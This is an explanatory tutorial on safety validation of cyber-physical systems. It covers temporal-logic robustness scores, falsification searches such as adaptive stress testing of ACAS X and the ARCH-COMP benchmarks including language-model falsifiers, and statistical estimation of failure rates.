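| □[a,b] φ | the smallest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest score of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t' from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ψ's score at t' and φ's lowest score from t to t'; then take the largest result |

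In the aircraft formula, d_h < 500 scores 500 − d_h and d_v < 100 scores 100 − d_v. "And" takes the smaller of these, and "not" reverses the sign, which gives max(d_h − 500, d_v − 100). "Always" then takes the minimum over time. Here is a run with three moments:

| d_h | d_v | d_h − 500 | d_v − 100 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 50 | 1500 | −50 | 1500 |
| 600 | 80 | 100 | −20 | 100 |
| 450 | 130 | −50 | 30 | 30 |

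The run scores 30. At the third moment the aircraft were too close horizontally, but their vertical separation exceeded the requirement by 30 feet. If the last pair had been (450, 90), the run would have scored −10 and failed.

A score of exactly 0 doesn't show whether the run passed. For the braking robot, the condition n > 0 has a score of n, so a run that ends over the edge scores 0 instead of a negative number. If the condition is n > 0.5 instead, a run that stops at cell 2 scores 1.5, one that stops at cell 1 scores 0.5, and one that goes over the edge scores −0.5. *Automated Repair of Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems in Simulink Requirements Tables* (Babikian, Di Sandro and colleagues, 2026) handles ties by adding or subtracting 0.00001, depending on whether the condition allows equality.

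Robustness measures how far a run is from failure, not how likely the run is. The robot may stop at cell 1 because the sensor misread at cell 2 (9.4% of runs) or because the brakes slipped there (4.2%), and both kinds of run score 0.5. The usual score also ignores how long before the deadline an event happens, so a vehicle that reaches its goal after 20 seconds scores the same as one that takes 99. Other versions of robustness measure that time.

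### Smoothing the score

Because the score is built from minimums and maximums, it usually depends on one variable at one moment. In the safe aircraft run, changing the last vertical separation by a foot changes the score by a foot, but small changes to the other five numbers have no effect. A search that follows the slope of the score therefore gets little guidance, and the slope jumps whenever the lowest value shifts to a different moment.

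The usual remedy is to use smooth formulas in which every value contributes a little. For m values a₁ to a_m and a positive constant k,

min ≈ −(1/k) log Σ e^(−k aᵢ)

max ≈ (1/k) log Σ e^(k aᵢ)

*A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) shows that the smooth minimum is at most log(m)/k below the true minimum. A larger k makes the approximation more accurate but less smooth. Kapoor and colleagues say that deep learning practitioners commonly make the approximation more accurate towards the end of the optimization.

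However, this smooth maximum is always too high, so a failing run can get a positive score. Gilpin and colleagues replace it with a weighted average, Σ aᵢ e^(k aᵢ) / Σ e^(k aᵢ), which is never higher than the true maximum. With that change, a positive score guarantees that the run satisfies the formula. The two aircraft runs show the difference:

| Method | k | Safe run | Failing run |
|---|---|---|---|
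| Exact | – | 30 | −10 |
| Usual smooth formulas | 0.1 | 30 | −10 |
| Usual smooth formulas | 0.01 | 23 | 6 |
| With the weighted average | 0.1 | 30 | −11 |
| With the weighted average | 0.01 | −36 | −58 |

When k is 0.01, the usual formulas give the failing run a passing score, and the weighted average gives the safe run a failing score. A validator can catch both errors by also computing the exact score of every simulated run, which takes very little computation compared with the simulation.

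### Variables on different scales

Babikian and colleagues give an example in which an engine reaches 4,765 revolutions per minute (rpm), 115 over its limit, but the run scores only −3.69. The limit applies only while the throttle is between 0 and 100%, and the throttle was at 96.31%, 3.69 points below the top of that range. An "if … then" formula takes the larger of the two scores, −3.69 for the throttle condition and −115 for the engine limit, so the result doesn't measure how far the engine exceeded its limit.

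Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification*, describe the scale problem, in which a term with large values hides changes in a term with small ones. Suppose a car must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine runs above 4,000 rpm, which gives a score of max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20) at each moment. At 2,000 rpm the score is 2,000 at any ordinary speed. Slowing the car down leaves the score unchanged, so the search can't detect that doing so brings the car closer to a violation. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would make the engine-speed term 60 times larger.

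With "and", the variable with the smaller range tends to determine the score instead. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot whose position, between 0 and 10, must exceed 5 and whose battery level, between 0 and 100, must exceed 30. At position 6, the score is 1 for any battery level from 31 to 100.

The standard fix is normalisation, which divides each margin by a typical size for that variable. Dividing the aircraft's horizontal margins by 500 and its vertical margins by 100 changes the scores of the three moments from 1500, 100 and 30 to 3, 0.2 and 0.3. The run still passes, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign, but the second moment now has the lowest score instead of the third. Whether 100 feet of horizontal margin is really tighter than 30 feet of vertical margin depends on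 how quickly the aircraft can lose each, so an engineer has to choose divisors that suit the system.

Corso and colleagues note that the variables' ranges may not be known in advance. A badly chosen range can also make a comfortable margin look like a near-failure. In *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), a speed margin of 45 becomes 0.02 when divided by a range of 2,100 that covers both speed and engine rpm. Zhang and colleagues do not combine the scores. Their algorithm picks one condition at a time to try to violate, based on which has been yielding the most progress, and changing the units barely affects its results.

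### When the specification is wrong

Validation algorithms take the specification as given, so if it is wrong, their results can be useless even when the algorithms work correctly. *Early Validation of High-level Requirements on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Vašíček, 2025) cites an aerospace industry study that traced about 70% of errors in large systems to the specification of requirements. Engineers found more than half of those errors only when they tested the assembled system, when a fix costs about 16 times as much.

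One common error is to leave out a harm. The aircraft formula has no term for the ground, so a policy that avoids another plane by flying into a hillside satisfies it. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test of how well AI models write specifications for computer programs, describes a model that was supposed to specify that two numbers have no common factor greater than 1. It required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. A program with the same mistake could pass a formal proof against that specification. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 specification errors in a set of 300 programming problems. In nine of them, a proof had succeeded before human reviewers noticed the error, because the proof compared the specification with an executable version that contained the same mistake.

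A run can also satisfy a formula vacuously, without testing the part that matters. Suppose the braking robot's specification is □(near → brake). The policy always brakes when the sensor reads "near", so every run passes. In one run in a thousand, the sensor wrongly reads "far" at both cell 2 and cell 1, and the robot drives over the edge without braking. That run passes too, because "near" is never true. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), researchers had an efficient way to detect vacuous passes by 2001. A simple check is to replace "brake" with something impossible and see whether the run still passes.

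Babikian and colleagues found many such formulas when they had an algorithm rewrite faulty requirements to fit recorded runs of six industrial models. In the most productive version, 557 rewritten requirements fitted every run, but only 267 passed a further check, which rejected formulas that were trivially true or compared incompatible units, such as engine speed with throttle percentage. The proportion may be different for requirements written by engineers.

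The opposite error is a specification so strict that blameless runs fail. Under □(near → ◇[0,1] halted), the braking robot fails whenever its brakes slip, even if it then stops safely at cell 1, as it does in 4.2% of runs. Toyota Research Institute of North America argues that "never crash" is not a sufficient requirement and needs an "unless" clause. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. If another car cuts in 15 metres ahead and stops instantly, no policy can prevent a collision by braking.

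Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call such results false rejections in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, and say that most methods that test cars in critical situations produce them. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) found that the CARLA Leaderboard, a driving benchmark, could not separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. Their method measures how quickly each car can brake and accelerate, and generates only situations that the car could handle safely. An engineer can write a similar exemption into the formula by requiring the car to avoid a collision only if the other car leaves it enough room to stop. But each exemption also makes it easier for a run to pass vacuously.

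*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) turned German traffic rules for dual carriageways into formulas and found that human drivers violated these formulas to varying extents. Some violations may be real offences, and others may result from errors in the formulas. The paper left distinguishing the two to later work.

People often miss these errors when they read the formula. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people whether STL specifications guaranteed that a team would win a simple game of capture the flag. Participants chose the right answer out of three 45% of the time, and when a specification allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Translating the symbols into English made no significant difference. The 13 participants who knew formal methods were about as confident when wrong as when right. The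 game was new to everyone and most participants were not specialists, so engineers checking a familiar system may do better. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people example runs alongside the formula. For □(near → brake), one run that passes but ends over the edge would reveal the mistake.

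## Searching for runs that fail

The simplest way to find a failure is to draw disturbances at random and simulate until a run fails. For the braking robot this takes about 116 runs on average, but for a good collision-avoidance system it could take many millions. Falsification algorithms need fewer simulations because they use the results of earlier runs to choose the next disturbances. They treat the task as a minimisation problem, searching the disturbance lists x that the models allow for the one whose run f(x) has the lowest robustness. The search can stop at the first negative score, which marks a failure, even if it isn't the minimum.

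The braking robot example is small enough that we can list every failing run. The robot always reaches cell 2. From there, a misreading or a slide takes it to cell 1, where another misreading or slide takes it over the edge.

| At cell 2 | At cell 1 | Probability of the run |
|---|---|---|
| misreading | slide | 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.00495 |
| slide | slide | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0022275 |
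| misreading | misreading | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| slide | misreading | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00045 |

The most likely failure is a misreading followed by a slide. But all four runs have a robustness of −0.5, so a search that only minimises robustness could just as well return a slide followed by a misreading, which is 11 times less likely. Corso and colleagues describe a simple fix, which is to keep the usual score for safe runs but score a failing run as −p(x), the negative of its probability. The search then continues past the first failure and moves towards more likely ones.

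Search algorithms fall into three families: black-box optimisation, tree search and reinforcement learning. They differ mainly in how much control they need over the simulator.

### Optimising the whole list of disturbances

A black-box optimiser submits a complete list x and gets back one number, the score. It does not require access to the simulator's state, so it works even when a supplier keeps that state secret.

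Simulated annealing repeatedly makes a random change to a single list. If the new run scores lower, the search keeps the change. If the new run scores higher by Δ, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔ). With β = 2, for example, a change that raises the score by 1 has a 14% chance of being kept. Sometimes keeping a worse list lets the search escape a local minimum, a list whose run is safe but that no small change improves. Raising β over time makes the search keep worse lists less often.

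Evolutionary methods keep a population of lists. In each generation, the algorithm favours the lists with the lowest scores, splices parts of them together and makes a few random changes. Corso and colleagues note that these methods aren't guaranteed to converge but can work in very large search spaces. The same approach can evolve descriptions of failures. Each member of the population is then a temporal-logic formula about the disturbances, and the algorithm looks for a formula that leads to failure whenever it holds. A formula such as "the sensor misreads at cell 2 and the brakes slip at cell 1" would help an engineer more than a list of numbers.

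Bayesian optimisation suits slow simulations. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the score of any untried list and how uncertain that prediction is. The algorithm uses both to choose the most promising list, simulates it, and refits the model with the result. Gaussian processes become impractical when the list is long or there are many past runs.

Other methods also search a surrogate, which imitates the system but takes less computation to run. In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) train a neural network or a decision tree on simulated runs and search it for failures. Some of these failures exist only in the surrogate, so they rerun each one on the real system. If the failure does not occur there, they exclude it and search again.

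All these methods search the space of complete lists of inputs, which grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Testers usually shrink it by specifying an input at a few moments, called control points, and interpolating between them. The search then can't find a failure that requires a sudden, brief change in the input between two control points.

Flat scores also make the search harder. The braking robot's robustness can only be 1.5, 0.5 or −0.5. If every number in x starts at 0.5, the robot stops at cell 2, and no small change to x affects the score. Annealing then moves at random until one of the numbers crosses a threshold.

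### Growing a tree of states

Tree search builds a failing run one piece at a time and reuses the beginnings of earlier runs. The best-known version is the rapidly exploring random tree, which comes from robot path planning. It starts from the initial state and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a random target state.
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
3. Choose a disturbance that should move the system from that state towards the target. With a black box, this means trying several.
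4. Simulate one step and add the resulting state to the tree.

Random targets pull the tree towards regions it has not yet explored, and the search ends when a branch reaches a failure.

Reusing a saved state reduces the number of simulations needed to find a failure of the braking robot. A random run reaches cell 1 with probability 0.145, so reaching it takes about 7 runs on average. From cell 1, the robot goes over the edge with probability 0.0595, so a failure takes about 17 tries from there. A validator who can save the simulator's state at cell 1 therefore needs about 24 simulations, most of them only one step long, instead of the 116 needed when every run starts from the beginning.

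The simulator has to be able to return to a saved state or replay a run exactly, so the method fails if any randomness is outside the validator's control. The choice of distance measure also matters, because a car one metre from a wall and driving away from it is close to a collision in metres but may have no way to reach one. If the system can reach only a small part of the state space, most random targets are unreachable, and the algorithm keeps extending the same few states at the boundary without making progress. Corso and colleagues describe a fix that adds a penalty to a state's distance each time an attempt to extend it fails.

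Another variant grows the tree backwards from a failure. It found rare failures of an adaptive cruise control system more effectively than the ordinary version, but it used more computation, and it needs a simulator that can start in any state.

### Training an adversary

Reinforcement learning trains an adversary, a program that observes the state at each step and chooses the next disturbance. After each run, an algorithm adjusts the adversary so that it is more likely to choose disturbances that earned high rewards. Because the adversary reacts to what happens, it can handle randomness that it does not control. Many of these algorithms only need a simulator to restart and step forward, not to save states. But training can take many simulations and is often sensitive to its settings.

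If the simulator hides part of its state, the adversary may need to choose different disturbances for the same observation at different times. Sitorus and colleagues had this problem with their simulated ships, whose component models expose only their inputs and outputs. They gave the adversary a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier observations.

### Adaptive stress testing and ACAS X

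Adaptive stress testing, the method that Lee and colleagues developed, uses reinforcement learning to look for the most likely failure. Sitorus and colleagues give its reward as follows:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run ends in failure | a bonus of zero or more |
| The run ends without failure | −d, where d is the miss distance |
| Any other step | log p(x\|s), the log-probability of the disturbance |

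Probabilities multiply along a run, so their logarithms add. The step rewards therefore sum to the log-probability of all the disturbances, and the failing run with the highest total is the most likely failure. The miss distance measures how close a safe run came to failing, so the search can try to reduce it before it finds a failure.

The terms must be weighted so that failing runs score higher than safe ones. The braking robot's most likely run is safe and has a log-probability of −0.16, while its most likely failure has −5.31. Suppose the bonus is zero and d is the number of cells left. The safe run stops at cell 2 and totals −2.16, which is higher than the failure's total, so the adversary would learn not to interfere with the robot. Multiplying d by 10 lowers the safe run's total to about −20, and every failing run then scores higher than every safe one.

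*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) defines the ACAS X problem with an infinite penalty for any run that ends without a failure. Any failure therefore scores higher than any safe run, but a near miss gets the same penalty as an uneventful flight.

In the ACAS X tests, a failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the same separation limits as in the aircraft formula. The simulator modeled the sensors, the aircraft and the pilots. It had too many random quantities to control individually, so the adversary's only action at each step was to choose a random seed.

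Lee and colleagues chose the seeds with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree whose branches are sequences of seeds. The algorithm follows branches that have led to high rewards, adds a new random seed at the end, and completes the encounter with more random seeds. It then uses the result to update the value of every seed on the path.

The experiments covered encounters involving two or three aircraft. Lee and colleagues also ran a differential version that compares ACAS X with TCAS, the system it was designed to replace, by searching for encounters where one fails and the other does not. The comparison is useful because even an excellent system will fail in some encounters, and a regulator wants to know whether the new system has weaknesses that the old one lacked.

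The searches found near mid-air collisions involving the prototypes. The team reported them to the developers, who used them to guide development and assess risk. The encounters can be studied individually, but they do not give a collision rate, because the search is designed to steer towards collisions.

### The ARCH-COMP benchmarks

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, offers the most direct comparison of search algorithms. *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven falsification tools and for uniform random sampling. Each team ran its tool ten times on each requirement, with at most 1,500 simulations per run. The score is the number of runs that found a failure, followed by the average number of simulations those runs needed. The organisers re-simulated many of the submitted failures to check them.

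FReaK was the strongest tool on these benchmarks. It fits a surrogate with linear dynamics to the simulations so far and computes the states that the surrogate can reach. A solver then finds the surrogate's least robust run. FReaK tries that run on the real model and, if the run doesn't fail, refits the surrogate with the new data.

One requirement, AT1, shows why the choice of algorithm matters. A simulated car with an automatic transmission must keep its speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random sampling found no failure in ten runs, while FReaK found one in every run, after 4.8 simulations on average. The failing inputs lie in a tiny corner of the search space. With full throttle throughout and no braking, the car reaches 120.2. If the driver holds full throttle at the first three control points and then releases it, the car reaches 119.6 within the time limit and passes.

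On CC5, a requirement for a line of five cars, however, random sampling needed 28.5 simulations on average, fewer than any of the seven tools. The organisers declined to name a winner. Some tools needed tuning for each problem, and one team reverse-engineered each model to write hints for its search. The simulation counts also exclude the time a tool spends deciding what to simulate next.

### Language models as falsifiers

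The algorithms above work only with numbers. They treat AT1 as ten unnamed inputs and a score, and make no use of the fact that some of the inputs control a throttle. Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a language model the formula and the names of the inputs and outputs, and ask it for an input that will violate the requirement. If the simulated run passes, they add the score, a sample of the output values, and the moment that determined the score to the prompt, and ask again.

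They tested this tool, LLM-Falsifier, on 21 ARCH-COMP requirements, using OpenAI's gpt-5-mini. To save money, they allowed only 100 simulations per run. It beat the best 2025 competitor on 12 requirements and tied on two. On six requirements, it found a failure with its first simulation in all ten runs. The table shows some of the widest gaps in both directions. Each entry gives the number of successful runs out of ten, with the average number of simulations in brackets.

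| Requirement | Random | FReaK | LLM-Falsifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT1: car stays below 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) |
| AT54: car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it | 3 (932.0) | 10 (2.4) | 0 |
| NN: levitating magnet settles near its target | 10 (38.6) | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97.0) |
| NNx: magnet overshoots, then settles near 2 | 0 | 10 (192.3) | 10 (1.0) |
| CCx: five cars in a line keep their distance | 7 (338.1) | 10 (110.5) | 10 (9.0) |
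| SC: steam condenser holds its pressure | 0 | 10 (45.1) | 0 |

The language model does best where the variable names reveal the answer. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues could not see gpt-5-mini's reasoning, but a different model, asked about AT1, identified high throttle and low brake as the inputs needed. They also tested a smaller model on AT1 with the names and the formula removed. It needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one run out of ten, compared with 1.4 simulations and no failures when both were restored. The benchmarks have been public for years, so they may also have been in the models' training data. A company's own system with variable names like "sig_417" would be a harder test.

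AT54, by contrast, is difficult because gears are whole numbers. The score takes only a few values, as it does for the braking robot, so the feedback barely changes from one attempt to the next.

The 2026 competition included a similar tool, GLLMPro, which uses GPT-5. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) reports that it too falsified AT1 on the first simulation in every run. Inputs in this part of the competition had to be constant between control points, which made AT54 easier for random sampling. GLLMPro falsified AT54 in all ten runs but needed 161 simulations on average, compared with 47.9 for random sampling. CRLFal, a reinforcement-learning tool, averaged 23.3 simulations on AT54 and 30.7 on AT1.

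Both language-model tools used models from 2025. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues found that larger models given more reasoning generally needed fewer simulations, so newer ones would probably improve on these figures. The main drawback is time, since each attempt with gpt-5-mini took about 82 seconds on the car benchmark. That is worthwhile only when simulations are slow or expensive. For future work, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues suggest letting a language model make the first guesses and a numerical method refine them.

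### Failures that no policy could avoid

A search that can choose any disturbance will often choose one that would make any policy fail. Sitorus and colleagues describe earlier maritime work in which the adversary set another ship's accelerations at short, fixed intervals. It found collisions, but the other ship sometimes steered continuously at the ship under test, which no ordinary captain would do.

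Adaptive stress testing discourages this behaviour by rewarding likely disturbances. How well this works depends on the disturbance model. If the model makes sudden swerves too probable, the search will return them. Even a likely failure may be unavoidable. For example, the braking robot's second most likely failure is two slides in a row. The policy braked both times, and no policy could have done better once the robot was at cell 2.

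Traffic rules can also restrict the adversary. Corso and colleagues cite work that penalises simulated drivers for breaking these rules, which makes the remaining collisions harder to blame on the other driver. But real drivers speed and run red lights, and a self-driving car has to cope with many such drivers, so a search that allows only lawful traffic would miss important failures.

Sitorus and colleagues restrict the movements themselves. Their adversary chooses waypoints for the other ship, each of which must bring it closer to its destination. The first version produced realistic routes but found only near-collisions, so they let the adversary control several ships at once. Tighter limits on the adversary make the routes more realistic but also make it harder to find any failure.

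Blame criteria don't restrict the adversary, but classify the failures after the search. A collision counts against the car only if the car broke a rule, or if a competent reference driver in the same situation would have avoided it. It is hard to decide when "the situation" begins. Suppose a car drives too fast in fog and a pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead. No driver could stop in time from that moment, so the collision wouldn't count against the car under a criterion that starts there, but it would under one that starts ten seconds earlier, because the car was already going too fast.

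### When a search finds nothing

A search can find no failures even when the system is unsafe, as the steam condenser in the table above shows. In 2025, FReaK found failures of the condenser in all ten of its runs, and no other tool found any. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and Khandait and colleagues report no failure from any tool that year, although the benchmark had not changed.

A search that finds no failure is evidence that the system has none only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed. For searches that use annealing or reinforcement learning, the probability of finding an existing failure is usually unknown. Testers can get some idea of it by planting a known fault in the system and checking whether the search finds it, though a planted fault may be easier to find than a real one.

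Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests have filled the space of possibilities. Corso and colleagues describe several:

- Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball in the disturbance space that contains no test. A smaller value means smaller gaps.
- Average dispersion lays a grid over the space and measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, capped at the grid spacing δ. Coverage is 1 minus the average of these distances divided by δ.
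- Star discrepancy compares each region's share of the tests with its share of the volume and takes the largest difference. It is close to 0 when the tests are evenly spread.

Such measures can show that a search tested only one region, but not that the gaps between tests are safe. For the braking robot, only four of the six numbers in x affect the outcome (u and v at the second and third steps). Suppose a tester tries every combination of eight evenly spaced values of each, from 0.0625 to 0.9375. These 4,096 tests achieve 100% average-dispersion coverage measured on the same grid. Yet none of them fails, because a slide occurs only when v is above 0.95 and a misreading at cell 1 only when u is above 0.99. The same number of random runs would produce about 35 failures.

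A finer grid would find them, but the number of tests rises steeply. Trying 20 values for each of the four numbers takes 160,000 tests. A driving simulation with 50 numbers would take 20⁵⁰.

Measuring coverage over states instead of disturbances keeps the space smaller when runs are long. But if many states are unreachable, coverage can never get near 100%, and the tester cannot tell whether a gap is unexplored or cannot be reached. The tester can stop when new tests no longer raise coverage, but this also happens when the algorithm is stuck.

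Part-X, a tool in the competition, also estimates how much of the input space fails. It divides the space into regions, predicts the scores in each with a Gaussian process, and reports 95% confidence bounds on the failing share. On a benchmark in which an F-16 fighter must avoid hitting the ground, Part-X found no failure, and both bounds were 0. In *ARCH-COMP 2025*, four other tools found failures of the same aircraft in all ten of their runs. On the five-car requirement CCx, Part-X found failures in nine runs out of ten but still put both bounds at 0, probably because the failing regions were so small that the estimate missed them. Such bounds depend on the fitted model being accurate where no test has been run.

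### Repairing a policy and testing it again

After a search finds a failure, engineers usually change the policy and replay the failing run. Suppose a search on the braking robot returns only the most likely failure, a misreading at cell 2 followed by a slide at cell 1. An engineer changes the policy so that the robot brakes on its second step whatever the sensor reads, then replays the recorded disturbances.

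In the original run the robot never braked at cell 2, so the second step's brake number, v, had no effect. The repaired policy does brake there, so v now decides the outcome. If the recording happens to contain v = 0.30, the brakes hold, the robot stops at cell 2, and the policy passes its only test.

But the repaired robot still fails about three times in a thousand runs:

| Failing run | Before the repair | After the repair |
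|---|---|---|
| misreading, then slide | 0.00495 | 0 |
| slide, then slide | 0.0022275 | 0.002475 |
| misreading, then misreading | 0.001 | 0 |
| slide, then misreading | 0.00045 | 0.0005 |

The repair was worth making because it removed about two-thirds of the failures. But the two remaining failures became slightly more likely, since the robot now brakes at cell 2 in every run instead of in nine runs out of ten. The replayed test could not reveal this because the engineer had chosen the repair to pass that test, so passing it was no evidence about other runs.

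A larger collection of old failures has the same weakness. If a search returns 500 collisions that share one cause, a narrow fix may remove them all. The old failures are still useful as regression tests, which catch later updates that bring back an old fault. To learn whether the new policy is safer, the validator has to search again, with new random seeds and at least as many simulations as before.

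A trained adversary may need more training after the policy is repaired, because it learned to exploit the old policy's weaknesses. Sitorus and colleagues report that the adversary they trained against one version of a ship's collision-avoidance system could be made effective against another. The differential search that Lee and colleagues used to compare ACAS X with TCAS would also work here. With the old policy in place of TCAS, it would look directly for runs that the old policy survives and the repaired one does not.

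## Estimating the failure rate from ordinary simulation

A search can't give a failure rate because it steers simulations towards failures. Monte Carlo estimation instead samples every disturbance from its probability distribution in the models. If k of N runs fail, the validator estimates the failure probability p as k/N.

To see how large the error is likely to be, score each run 1 if it fails and 0 if it passes. This number has mean p and variance p(1 − p). Averaging N independent runs divides the variance by N, so the standard deviation of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the error as a fraction of p:

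relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN))

The braking robot fails with probability 0.0086275 (computed exactly in a later section). Estimating this probability with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 11,500 runs, of which about 99 fail. When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of failures. A 10% error thus requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If one run in a billion fails, getting that many takes about 100 billion runs.

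The formula does not include the number of disturbances, so for the same p, Monte Carlo estimation needs no more runs when the list x has 50 numbers than when it has 4. A grid of tests would need more.

The usual approximate 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when failures are few. For three failures in 300 runs, it gives −0.1% to 2.1%, although a failure rate can't be negative. Clopper and Pearson's exact method, which gave the intervals for the robot's sensor, gives 0.21% to 2.89%. For 99 failures in 11,500 runs, the exact method gives 0.70% to 1.05%. Both exact intervals assume that the runs are independent and that the policy and the models stay the same throughout.

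### When no run fails

If the true failure rate is p, the probability that N independent runs all pass is (1 − p)^N. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

If N independent simulation runs produce no failures, a validator can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/N). At any higher rate, the runs would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. The bound is about 3/N when N is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 runs, the bound is 0.99%.

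Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* that the confidence level of such a test limits how often an unacceptable system passes by luck, but doesn't show how good a particular system is.

The test also rejects many acceptable systems. Suppose the requirement is a failure rate below 1%. The braking robot meets it, but would complete 300 runs without a failure only 7.4% of the time. Allowing one failure in 473 runs gives the same protection against bad systems but raises the robot's chance of passing to only 8.5%, because its failure rate is close to the limit. A test that the robot would pass 80% of the time takes about 30,000 runs.

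If a tester sees one failure in a 299-run test, then continues to 473 runs and applies the second rule, a system that fails exactly 1% of the time has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. Each further extension raises that chance again. Sequential tests avoid this error by setting the rules for stopping in advance. But Betschinske and colleagues calculate that, at 99% confidence, the standard sequential test can finish sooner than a zero-failure test only if the tester accepts at least a 92% chance of rejecting a system that is good enough.

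### Starting from a prior

Bayesian estimation gives a probability for the failure rate itself. The validator starts with a prior, usually a Beta distribution. Its two parameters, a and b, act like a record of earlier failures and passes. After k failures in N runs, the new distribution is

Beta(a + k, b + N − k)

With a = b = 1, every failure rate is equally probable before any runs. After 300 runs without a failure, the rate is below 0.99% with probability 95%, which matches the earlier bound. Jeffreys' prior, a common alternative with a = b = 0.5, puts more weight on rates near zero and lowers the bound to 0.64%. The braking robot's true rate is 0.86%, so the 0.64% bound is wrong whenever the robot completes 300 runs without a failure.

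A prior can also include evidence from an older version. If that version failed 3 times in 1,000 runs, adding those results to the flat prior gives Beta(4, 998), and 300 clean runs of the new version lower the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to 0.59%. However, most of the runs behind that bound tested the old version. Betschinske and colleagues warn that small changes can greatly alter a system's behaviour, and that there is no standard method for deciding how much old evidence to keep. They recommend using the flat prior until there is one.

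### Bounding the next run's score

The bounds above use only whether each run passed, while conformal prediction uses the robustness scores to bound the score of the next run. Suppose 99 runs have been scored and one more is simulated. If all 100 come from the same distribution, the new run is equally likely to take any rank. It scores below the fifth lowest of the 99 only if it is one of the five lowest of the 100, which has a probability of at most 5%. So its score is at least the fifth lowest of the 99 with probability at least 95%. In general, the next run's score is at least the k-th lowest of n earlier scores with probability at least 1 − k/(n + 1).

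For the braking robot, the fifth lowest of 99 scores is nearly always 0.5. The next run will therefore stop at cell 1 or earlier with probability at least 95%. (The true figure is 99.1%.)

The method needs no prior and no formula for the distribution of scores. It assumes only that the runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. However, the 95% is an average over many repetitions, each with 99 fresh runs. A lucky set of runs can give a bound that more than 5% of later runs will violate. For instance, the next run scores at least as high as the lowest of 300 earlier runs with probability at least 300/301. Even so, 300 passes do not prove that the failure rate is below 0.33%, because the robot can produce the same result with a failure rate of 0.86%.

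*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound based on the lowest score already observed in N independent runs. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, at most a share ε of future runs will score below it. For 99 runs and ε = 5%, the confidence is 99.4%. If the lowest score is positive, no run failed, and this is the same as the zero-failure bound.

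### Thresholds per hour and per mile

Regulators usually set limits per hour or per mile, so the validator has to know how often the situation arises. A braking robot that approached an edge ten times an hour would go over it about once every 12 hours.

Many limits are based on what people already accept. ISO 21448, a standard for hazards a car can cause even when nothing in it is broken, gives the example of an emergency brake that activates for no reason. The limit is that this may happen no more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. If A is the accepted rate per mile and α is 1 minus the confidence, the car must drive −ln(α)/A miles without a false activation, which is the 3/N rule again. Not every false activation causes harm. If one in ten did, the engineer could accept ten times as many and drive a tenth of the distance, but would need good evidence for that fraction.

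For aircraft, He and colleagues cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour. Showing this by flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or a thousand aircraft flying continuously for about 340 years. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini recalls arguing in 1993 that flights before certification add almost no support to a claim of such a low failure rate. Confidence in the claim has to come from other evidence, which Strigini and Bev Littlewood also found too weak.

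### The 275-million-mile argument

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied the same statistics to self-driving cars. They took US death, injury and crash rates from 2013 as the human benchmark and calculated how far a fleet would have to drive:

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
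|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than the benchmark, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

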